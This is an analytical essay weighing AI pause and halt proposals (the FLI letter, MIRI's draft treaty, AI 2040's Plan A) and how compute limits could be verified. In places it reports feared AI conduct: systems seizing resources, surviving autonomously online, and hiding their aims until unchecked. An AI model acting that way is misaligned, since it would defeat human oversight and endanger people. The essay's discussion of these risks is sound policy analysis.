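# Have AI-risk pessimists proposed a feasible policy that would lower extinction risk?

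## Tyler Cowen's argument and the first replies

Pessimists about artificial intelligence, whom critics call "doomers", think that advanced AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction. They mostly fear superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. They argue that people will give such a system goals, because a system that pursues goals is more useful than one that only answers questions. On this view, control over money, computers and people helps with almost any ambitious goal, and a system that thinks faster than its makers and can copy itself would be good at gaining that control. Human survival would then depend on whether the system's goals happened to include it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend. Pessimists hold that nobody knows how to do this for a system smarter than the people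 checking it.

The pessimists differ widely on the odds. In spring 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic, put it above 90%. In *AI 6 Agents of Change* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, cited a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

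The dispute became public in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then the leading frontier model (a term for the most capable general AI models of their time). Within weeks, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In this debate, a pause means a stop to training more capable models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Yudkowsky replied in *Time* that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so six months would not be enough (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, 2023).

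### Cowen's case against stopping

On 27 March, just before the letter appeared, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, published "Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history" on the blog Marginal Revolution (Cowen 2023). He argues that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a radical technology. No one at the beginning of the printing press knew that it would help bring about both the scientific revolution and the wars of religion, and anyone reasoning in advance about fire would have had excellent grounds for banning it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" about extinction scenarios, because every specific future is unlikely, including the fatal ones. He also thinks clever people argue themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than the way a working society hangs together, so the longer they reason from a blank slate,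 the darker their conclusions become. Cowen did not oppose safety research, and had funded some alignment work through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

Agnosticism alone would not justify going ahead with AI. Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody boards a plane without knowing whether it can land, and replies that staying on the ground is no longer an option. Most living Americans have lived with American dominance abroad and without truly radical technological change. He thinks that dominance is now under strain and that radical change is beginning. So there is no "ongoing stasis" left to protect, and the question is whether people get something in return for the upheaval. AI would at least give them cheap intelligence and some help against other existential risks.

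Cowen's argument depends more on this step than on the printing press comparison, but the end of the old world does not settle how fast frontier models improve. A world with a crisis over Taiwan and a two-year pause in AI development would not be static, and it could still be safer than the same world without the pause. Cowen also needs to show that nobody can slow AI down, and his essay argues for this only briefly. He writes that international cooperation is not available when governments "can't even resurrect the WTO or make the UN work". That leaves a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops whatever the others do. If America did that, he argues, China would take the lead and the world would get a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Cowen wanted AI to prolong American hegemony, and in 2023 American companies were ahead.

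A week later, in the Bloomberg column *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (3 April), Cowen (2023) predicted that even a voluntary pause would draw in regulators and Congress. Politicians would polarise the issue, and the delay might go on indefinitely, since no one had said what proof would allow work to resume. In an excerpt he posted as *The game theory of an AI pause* (2023), he also argued that allies such as Israel and Japan might build their own models if America stopped, which would spread the technology further. A small company with an unfinished product would lose its prospects, while the incumbents would keep theirs.

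The question about proof is the best part of the column. The letter called for powerful systems to go ahead only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Nobody could apply that standard without much more detail.

### The first replies

Scott Alexander focused mainly on the unpredictability premise. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he reduced Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers seeing an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The situation would be radically uncertain, but no one would conclude that it was safe.

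Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument. One version is that the base rate of extinction is low, because humanity has survived all of its hundred or so major inventions. But among human ancestors, a more intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times, and the older species vanished each time, which gives a base rate near 100%. The rate depends on the comparison chosen, and Cowen had not defended his. Another version is that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. That works only if the outcomes are equally likely, and anyone can lower the figure by inventing more of them. Alexander concluded that someone with no information should say 50%, so Cowen needed an argument for any lower number. This is Alexander's weakest point, because the 50% also depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

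Cowen replied within days, in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), that this was "a gross misrepresentation". He said Alexander had ignored the point that "this is all happening anyway", the China argument, and Knightian uncertainty (uncertainty to which nobody can attach odds). He also made a new argument, that people cannot do much more for safety until they have seen more of the progress. According to *AI 6 Agents of Change*, Alexander responded with an analogy to climate change. If China will not stop burning coal, that is a real obstacle to limiting warming, but it doesn't affect whether warming is dangerous.

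Alexander's logic is better, because not knowing whether the plane can land is a reason to stay off it. But Cowen is right that the rebuttal doesn't answer the practical half of his argument. A reader could accept a 33% risk and still think that no government can reduce it.

Mowshowitz answered both halves of Cowen's argument, almost paragraph by paragraph. On prediction, he denied that the danger rests on any specific scenario. He argued that things that are smarter, faster and easy to copy tend to take over from things that are not, and that good outcomes are the ones that need particular events to go right. This would make Cowen's agnosticism a reason for pessimism, though Mowshowitz supports the general picture mainly by analogy. On stasis, he used the analogy of flying, saying that if everyone must fly eventually, people should work on air safety and build a different plane. On China,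 he doubted that Chinese developers could do much beyond imitation, and he thought that declaring an agreement impossible makes the race worse. He added that even if America has to race, doing so may carry a 50% chance of death (the number was only an illustration), and the people running the race should say so.

Mowshowitz's reply to the Bloomberg column was more concrete. He wrote that Cowen treats every repeated prisoner's dilemma as ending in mutual betrayal. In that game each player gains by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated, and players can often sustain cooperation when they play repeatedly. He also pointed out that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, which at most three groups (Google, Microsoft with OpenAI, and Anthropic) could have trained within six months. The small company looking for a cancer cure would have carried on as before,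 which answers Cowen's concern about that side effect. His worry about politicians is harder to test. A YouGov poll found 69% of Americans in favour of a six-month pause, with support across party lines, but Mowshowitz thought the wording was slanted, and a poll is little guide to whether Congress would ever end a pause it had begun.

Mowshowitz admitted in his reply that he had no hope of preventing GPT-5 and knew of nobody who did, which helps Cowen's argument. *Pause AI Development* is sympathetic to a pause but likewise offers little hope of a good agreement unless leading AI researchers come to want one and help write the rules. So in early 2023, some of the people most willing to stop AI development had no plan they believed in.

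Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose posts on alignment Cowen had been recommending, did offer a plan. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, he rejected the unpredictability premise because a year earlier Cowen had been just as dismissive of forecasts that powerful AI could come soon, and the people who made those forecasts were now the ones worried about control. But he accepted the China premise outright. He put the risk at about 5% over twenty years, far below Alexander's estimate. He proposed a crash programme for alignment as an alternative to both a shutdown and a free-for-all. It would have billion-dollar budgets and the best machine-learning researchers, on the model of the American effort that sped up covid vaccines. The laboratories would also let independent auditors test each powerful new model. If the auditors found that a model could, for example, help build bioweapons or survive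 on its own on the internet, and it failed its safety checks, the company would not release it.

Aschenbrenner's case against an immediate pause is also more careful than Cowen's. He argues that arms control is stable when cheating gains little. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have changed nothing. In AI, better algorithms and chips make a powerful model easier to build every year, so if the leaders stopped, a cheat could soon overtake them. A six-month pause would also delay progress by less than six months, because companies would use the time to prepare a bigger training run. He allows for a later pause, after a frightening accident or credible evidence of an imminent threat, when alignment researchers could make better use of the time.

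At least one person worried about AI risk proposed a policy that required neither a treaty nor an act of Congress, but its effectiveness is doubtful. The audits come before release rather than before training, which is late if the danger is a model that can act by itself, and a company could ignore a result it disliked.

The libertarian critics were less interested in such schemes. Bailey (2023), in *Elon Musk, Andrew Yang, and Steve Wozniak Propose an A.I. 'Pause.'*, shares Cowen's distrust of foresight and cites failed predictions that famines would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, that three-quarters of animal species would die out by 2000, and that oil production would peak in 2006. Optimistic forecasts, such as moon colonies, failed too. Bailey argues that trial and error works and that a moratorium would stop the trials. He also doubts that China would join. His examples are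 a fair warning against confident predictions, but he chose them from the failures, and trial and error can't work for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from the error.

Adam Thierer, a technology-policy analyst, thought that existing law already had most of what it needed to govern AI. On the blog Technology Liberation Front, he quoted AEI's *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), which he had written with Brent Orrell and Chris Messerole. They argued that civil rights law, consumer protection, product recalls and the courts already govern algorithms, and that legislators can make new tools as actual problems arise. That is a sensible answer for a biased hiring program, but recalls and lawsuits come after the harm, so it does not address the pessimists' concern about extinction.

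### Where Cowen stands in 2026

Cowen has not changed his conclusion. In The Free Press in August 2026, he wrote that a friend had asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, and he answered, "Not much." He argued that even a financial crash would not do it, because he expects the foundations of AI to outlast any bankruptcies, just as Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. He also still cares about the American lead in AI. In a February podcast interview, The Long Game's *AI With a Western Soul* (2026), he called Western-made AI arguably the biggest soft-power win in history. The subheading of his March article in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", warns that America's enemies will not slow down.

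Cowen, an agnostic in 2023, is now making a fairly confident forecast about the pace of a radical technology. The two positions are compatible, since he can predict that AI will advance without predicting how it will affect people. But a bubble is a poor test of whether governments could slow AI, because investors' losses don't legally bar anyone from training a model.

Cowen has also kept asking pessimists to put their views in a form that economists respect. In 2023, he called for a mathematical model of extinction risk on the EconTalk podcast, as *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* records. By September 2026 he was asking for predictions that people could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he gets from people worried about safety is mostly bullish, such as buying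 Nvidia, taking a job at Anthropic, or betting on a sharp rise in the stock market. They believe that AI will become transformative and that this carries a real chance of extinction, and for an investor the first belief dominates. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the portfolio looks so much like an optimist's. It is less embarrassing than it sounds, because nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. People's investments therefore show how powerful they expect AI to be, but very little about how dangerous they think it is. A winning portfolio also wouldn't show that any policy works.

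### Four tests for a policy

"No workable policy" can mean several things, and Cowen's premises do not all support the same one. A policy is effective if carrying it out would lower the chance of extinction. The unpredictability premise bears on effectiveness, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can know whether a pause or racing ahead would help. The claim about stasis also bears on effectiveness, because it implies that a pause should be compared with a turbulent world rather than a calm one.

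A policy is politically feasible if governments could adopt it and keep it in force. When Cowen says that all this is happening anyway and advises talking to people in Washington, he is claiming that governments would not adopt a policy to lower extinction risk. In his Bloomberg column, he fears nearly the opposite, that they would adopt a pause and never end it. Both could be true at different times, but an opponent of a pause cannot rely on both at once.

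The premises about China and international cooperation concern strategic feasibility. A policy is strategically feasible only if each party does better by complying than by defecting, given what the others do. A politically feasible policy can fail this test, as when a popular national pause lets a rival take the lead.

Cowen says less about technical feasibility than about the other tests. A policy passes this test if inspectors could detect and stop breaches with means that exist or that engineers can build in time. Much of this is verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement. Cowen's doubts about cooperation depend on verification more than he acknowledges. A government has good reason to keep training its own systems if it cannot see what its rival is training. If it can, it could choose a conditional pause, which takes effect or continues only if the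 others pause too or a stated danger sign appears. The failures of the WTO and the UN do not show whether governments could monitor each other's training.

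## What pessimists have proposed, and whether it would lower the risk

The people who wanted a pause in early 2023 had hardly any plan for getting one. They have since written several, including a full draft treaty. The plans differ in what they would stop and in what must happen before work resumes. Both affect whether a plan would lower the risk, because a halt by itself only delays the danger. A halt lowers the chance of extinction if people use the time to learn how to control a superintelligence, or decide not to build one.

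### From six months to twenty years

The Future of Life Institute's letter made the most modest request, a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. It called on laboratories and outside experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. About 30,000 people signed, but the leading companies did not pause.

Few of the signatories seem to have wanted exactly that. In September 2023, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but *Pause For Thought* (2023), Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, reported that the organisers found nobody to defend a plain six-month pause. Like Aschenbrenner, most people expected the companies to spend the time preparing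 their next big training run.

PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a treaty that would stop every country from training the most powerful general AI systems until researchers know how to make them safe and governments can keep them under democratic control. This would fix two problems with the letter, because no rival could use the pause to overtake and no fixed date would end it too early. But someone would still have to decide when a system is safe, and on what evidence, which is the question Cowen raised about the letter.

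*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, would forbid anyone to build superintelligence for twenty years. It would also forbid some of the steps most likely to lead there, such as building AI systems that improve other AI systems. Governments would use that time to set up international institutions, and scientists would use it to learn to predict what a system can do before anyone builds it.

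Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposes a narrower ban in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, and he recommends "tool AI" that doesn't combine all three. A system that knows only protein chemistry, or that can't act for long without instructions, is unlikely to be able to take over the world. He would allow stronger systems only if people could show that they can control them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) guesses that people would give up more of AI's benefits this way than Aguirre hopes. That seems right, because the most useful systems at work are often general ones that can finish a job alone.

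### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Technical Governance Team compared several possible futures, including one with light regulation like today's and one in which countries sabotage each other's AI projects. The team found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) then set out what a halt would require.

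The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which would decide unanimously. Other countries would join over time. Scher and colleagues think anything smaller would fail quickly. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next country would probably take a couple of years to catch up if only the United States and China paused.

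Members would ban training above a set amount of computation (10²⁴ FLOP in the draft, less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model). They would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or that would help someone hide a training run. Scher and colleagues call the research ban "normally a bad idea" but defend it because the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years. Without the research ban, a fixed limit would therefore permit stronger and stronger models, and inspectors would eventually have to watch home computers. A single discovery can also sharply reduce the computation needed; the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut it about sevenfold.

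People could go on using the AI models they already have, and developers could still build narrow systems for purposes such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, so people would give up much less under a halt than its reputation suggests. The plan also depends on halting early enough. If someone has already trained a model that is dangerous to run, or one that can do much of AI research by itself, governments have to police the use of models as well as their training, and the draft mostly doesn't provide for that. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues judged their plan technically sufficient "if implemented today". Models are much stronger now, so a government taking up the draft would first have to check whether it is still early enough.

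Countries that stay out would face export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them, then sanctions and visa bans. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft also authorises targeted cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on a state or group that is trying to build superintelligence. Members would have to limit the harm, explain their actions publicly and end the attacks once the project stops. The agreement needs some way to deal with a non-member determined to go ahead. But a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war that kills more people than most AI accidents would, and any estimate of how much the halt lowers risk should include that danger.

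The halt has no end date and could last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it after alignment researchers have built up a record, over years, of solving the problems they set themselves, and after experts agree that the methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Members would hold a review conference every three years, and a country could leave on twelve months' notice. Because amendments need the consent of the whole Council, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other was convinced it was safe to proceed.

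### Plan A and the dispute about the exit

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a rival plan that would slow AI development without stopping it. *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it Plan A and offers it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, says that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

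*A short summary of AI 2040* lays out the steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and everyone stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which obliges the leading companies to publish their algorithms. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the others are doing. In the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts, the world stops again. It goes on to superintelligence only when researchers are confident about alignment, and it can wait indefinitely if they are not. Even with these controls, only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

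Plan A is meant to lower the risk by putting very capable AI systems to work on alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo says that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to do this work, while a billion aligned AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, might plausibly finish in a few years. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions, but he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% if the world adopts Plan A. By his estimates, the plan would remove most of the danger, though these are one forecaster's judgements and nobody has a way to test them. The authors put the chance that the world adopts Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20%.

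The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a longer halt similar to MIRI's. It takes the plan seriously and says it might be the better choice. The project's main objection, according to *A short summary of AI 2040*, is that a complete pause will almost certainly collapse within years or decades. One author estimates a roughly 35 to 40% chance that a deal collapses or loses much of its force within five years. If a pause will end anyway, the project argues, people should use the time to get useful safety work out of the strongest AI systems they can control. On this view, MIRI's plan lacks a good way to resume AI development.

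MIRI's sympathisers answer that the draft sets up a body that can change the rules, and that people with decades more knowledge will judge the evidence better. They add that Plan A is harder to run. Its regulators have to decide repeatedly whether a company has made a good enough argument that its next model is safe, and nobody has shown that regulators can do this reliably. MIRI's Council would face the same decisions once it began to approve new models.

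So the two plans' ways of ending a halt are more alike than the two sides suggest, and they disagree mainly about what to do during it. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems will be trustworthy enough to do alignment research, or able to solve the problem quickly, and making them more capable adds to the danger. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares would rather use the time to raise human intelligence. Carlsmith expects that to take more than a decade, which is a long time to rely on a treaty between rivals. Plan A makes better use of a short halt, while MIRI's draft is safer if the halt lasts. Neither plan includes a test that would show that a superintelligence is safe, and Kokotajlo himself warns that a clever system might hide its aims until it no longer needs to.

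Any exit also faces a practical obstacle. An American regulator can read a company's secrets and approve its model. Carlsmith points out that an international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so America would expect its algorithms to reach China, and perhaps a covert Chinese project, as soon as it applied for approval. Plan A gets around this obstacle by having everyone publish, but the leading country then gives up its lead in algorithms, and covert projects can read the results too.

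### Could a halt make things worse?

The participants in the 2023 debate mostly argued about whether a pause would be effective, and several thought it would raise the risk. Nora Belrose, a researcher at EleutherAI, made the longest case that it would raise the risk.

Chip factories would keep running during a pause on training. Companies could come out of the pause with much more computing power and use it all at once, so AI would improve in a sudden jump instead of in small steps that let people find and fix mistakes. The debaters called this the compute overhang. It is a good argument against a pause that ends on a fixed date, but a weaker one against a limit that governments raise in steps, testing the models each time, which is how Carlsmith thinks restraint should work. Under such a limit, a sudden jump would happen mainly if the agreement collapsed.

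A collapse of the agreement would be more dangerous under Plan A than under MIRI's draft, because Plan A deliberately builds up computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040, while the deal holds back progress in software. If the deal then failed, AI could improve itself far faster than if there had never been a deal. Kokotajlo acknowledges this danger and proposes that countries destroy the data centres built since the agreement if it breaks down. That would work if they did it, but a government that has just decided to race would have a strong reason to keep its newest machines. MIRI's draft would also let chips accumulate, under monitoring, but it would hold back research on better chips.

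Belrose's other main worry was that a halt would leave safety researchers with nothing good to study. She thought the alignment theory written before there were interesting AI systems had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, objected that some of that early work had pointed in the right direction. Belrose also took it as a good sign that developers had taught language models to behave well. Her critics replied that a model might behave well only because people have power over it, so its good behavior proves little. That dispute is still open, but her worry about study material is weaker now, because researchers under a halt today would keep models far more advanced than any she had in 2023, and they have not finished understanding those models.

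The debate also produced a version of the pause that accepts her point, called the "surgical pause". It would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to work on, and last only as long as the leader's advantage. If China were two years behind, the West would stop for slightly less than two years and resume while still ahead. One company could do this without a treaty. But nobody knows when AI is about to become dangerous, and a developer who pauses too late has already built the dangerous system. Nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, either. On MIRI's 2025 estimate of the American lead, the pause would have lasted less than six months, and Kokotajlo doubts that a few months are enough.

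The companies most worried about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so they might lose their lead to less careful developers. Belrose expected reckless researchers to move to laboratories in countries without a pause, and illegal laboratories in countries with one to rent computers abroad. This is the best objection to a unilateral pause and to any agreement with large gaps. It is stronger the further the followers can advance alone. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing America would also slow China. If so, even a national slowdown would be more useful than the critics allow.

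Carlsmith adds that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the eventual risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You do better to rush if your rival is rushing, but if your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and few prizes are worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on both governments believing something like them, because a leader who thinks the risk is imaginary will rush whatever the other side does.

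Matthew Barnett, then at the research group Epoch AI, shared Cowen's fear that a pause might never end. He noted that temporary bans on atmospheric nuclear tests and some kinds of genetic engineering had become permanent. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, more people could break the rules at home. Enforcing a ban for many decades might take a global police state, and if the ban collapsed, the overhang would arrive all at once.

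David Manheim, who favoured a moratorium, replied that most treaties do some good without achieving everything, and that none so far has led to global tyranny. Alexander thought that even voters who dislike AI would turn against a ban once it reached their laptops and gaming computers, long before it led to dictatorship. If he is right, a halt is more likely to lapse after some years than to end in tyranny. He was less sure that a ban couldn't become permanent, saying that nobody a century ago would have expected California to block new housing so successfully.

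MIRI's research ban is partly an answer to Barnett. If algorithms stop improving, home computers stay harmless, and governments have to track perhaps tens of thousands of specialists instead of everyone. Carlsmith is not fully reassured, because he thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody, anywhere, is doing secret research would be much scarier than counting chips. MIRI replies that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That is a fair comparison if someone manages to align one, but it doesn't make the surveillance harmless.

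Manheim came away thinking that the two sides mostly shared values and disagreed about predictions, especially about how hard alignment will be. The arguments are consistent with this, since someone who expects alignment to go well has little to gain from a pause and will notice each of its drawbacks.

### How long a halt is worth having

Carlsmith's essay is the most careful recent attempt to weigh the two sides. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He begins with an ideal world in which everyone obeys the halt and it ends when it should. Even there, waiting has a downside, because a safe superintelligence might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Another year's delay is then worth it if it lowers the risk from AI by more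 than roughly 0.75 percentage points, if one counts the lives of people now alive, or roughly 0.1 points, if one counts the survival of civilisation.

Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how fast the risk falls. If five years of research cut it from 20% to 15%, a full percentage point a year, the delay would be worthwhile on either measure. Another ten years that cut it only from 15% to 14.5% would not be worthwhile on either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, using a higher death rate and counting only people now alive, concludes that a delay of a few years is about the most they should want. Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight and would wait longer, but he rejects continuing a halt until someone has a formal proof of safety. Nobody has measured how much a year of research lowers the risk, so this model can't be used to decide when a halt should end, but it does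 show why the first years are probably worth the most.

Governments also have the best chance of securing those years. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would take just over two years to catch up with a leader who has stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A halt would slow research and lengthen these times, while AI systems that do AI research would shorten them. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. Scher and colleagues want decades, but they too accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race.

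Carlsmith's greatest fear about a halt is that it would concentrate power. A single international project, or one country strong enough to impose the rules on others, could abuse its position. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian governments, a risk he thinks people worried about safety have dismissed too quickly. He still supports serious work towards a halt, including an international one. But he disagrees with pessimists who would put all their effort into a ban and give up technical alignment work, because a halt that lasts only a few years helps mainly if researchers make progress during it.

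## Whether a limit on AI training could be checked

Even a halt of a few years depends on each government being able to check that the others have stopped. Most of the plans regulate chips, because ideas can't be inspected and a finished model is a file that anyone can copy. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, running together for weeks or months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

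Very few companies can make AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Probably only two or three of TSMC's factories run the process that most AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory these chips use. Inspectors who counted chips as they left a handful of factories would miss few new ones, if they could also enter the factories of China's growing chip industry.

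### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft limits training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval. A developer would need approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors would monitor it. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. A stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement began.

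The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (together worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be in a declared facility.

The limit on the size of undeclared clusters helps enforce the limit on training, because the largest undeclared cluster, with 16 H100 chips, would need years to exceed the main training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that in training, so 16 of them would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 50% use and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.

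The limit on further training is much easier to break. The same sixteen chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months, or about ten weeks on MIRI's assumptions. Someone could download an openly released model and train it further than the draft allows, without owning a cluster that must be declared. Sixteen chips have too little memory to retrain the very largest models easily, but this gap in enforcement still matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a sharp acceleration to 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which they mostly apply after a model's initial training.

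### From the register to the hidden site

The first check is a register in which each country would list, within 120 days, the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Governments could start this now, since it needs laws and paperwork but no new technology. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed to exchange the locations of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START treaty.

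Owners can lie, so inspectors would compare the register with sales records from chip makers and distributors, then look for undeclared clusters. How hard a cluster is to find depends on its size. The table combines the speed from the example above with Scher and colleagues' judgements about what governments could find.

| H100-equivalents in one cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding it |
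|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Intelligence services can probably find it |
| 1,000 | 29 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 9 to 10 months | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 5 years | Likely to be difficult |

Inspectors might not find a cluster of a thousand chips, which could break the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. But MIRI deliberately set the limit below the level at which it expects models to be dangerous. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eight years with a thousand chips, or nine to ten months with ten thousand. With today's methods, a secret project that posed a serious threat would therefore need a site large enough for intelligence services to find. This is a good reason to think a halt is technically feasible, though it gets weaker as training methods improve.

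Next, inspectors would visit the declared sites. This also works today. Anyone inside a data centre can see what it is, and counting chips is much like the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras. Military and intelligence data centres are harder to inspect. The draft would allow less intrusive checks there, which would give a government planning to cheat good reason to do so at one of these sites.

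Confirming what a cluster is computing is the least mature step. The draft would let companies keep running existing models for customers, and the same chips can also train new ones. To tell the two uses apart, inspectors could measure power use, heat and network traffic. They could also require operators to declare each job, then rerun some jobs to see whether the results match. Training, at least with the methods of 2025, moves far more data between chips than running a model does, so slow cables between the chips would prevent training but still let companies run existing models.

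Scher and colleagues say research on these methods is at an early stage, and they want inspectors on site continuously until better tools exist. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. That would work now, but people could no longer use the chips.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues more confidently that inspectors who could enter a site, question staff and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. That is plausible for a declared site, but these inspections wouldn't detect training at a site the inspectors don't know about.

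Finding hidden sites would take several kinds of evidence. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so the chips alone in a 100,000-chip cluster draw about 70 megawatts. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines that such a site needs, and burying them would be slow and visible. A government might hide its chips inside an aluminium smelter, which uses comparable power, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too. But a thousand chips draw less than a megawatt, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary industrial use. To find sites that small, governments would rely on spies, sales records, interviews with cooling technicians and other staff, and whistleblowers, whom they could offer money and asylum.

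These methods exist, and together they would make a large secret project risky, but they can't prove that there isn't one. Scher and colleagues expect China and America each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Smuggling makes this worse, and nobody has a good idea of where the existing chips are. The researchers estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

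### Chips that report where they are

Much of this checking would be easier if a chip could prove its location. In the most demanding version, the chip uses a secret key to answer a signal from a server at a known place, so that no other machine can answer for it. Neither the signal nor the reply can travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the server sending the signal, the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server.

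Location-checking software can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in China, but not what the chip is computing. An owner could refuse to install it, or a government might extract the chip's key. A missing chip would stop responding, and inspectors would know only that it was missing.

More ambitious designs would let the chip limit how it connects to other chips, or let inspectors disable it remotely. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that it would take two to five years to develop a version that protects against a competent government trying to cheat without being caught. Weaker versions could be ready in months. Manufacturers would then have to replace or refit the world's chips, and refitting might take another year or two. A government that wanted these checks in place for an emergency would have to start work on them well in advance.

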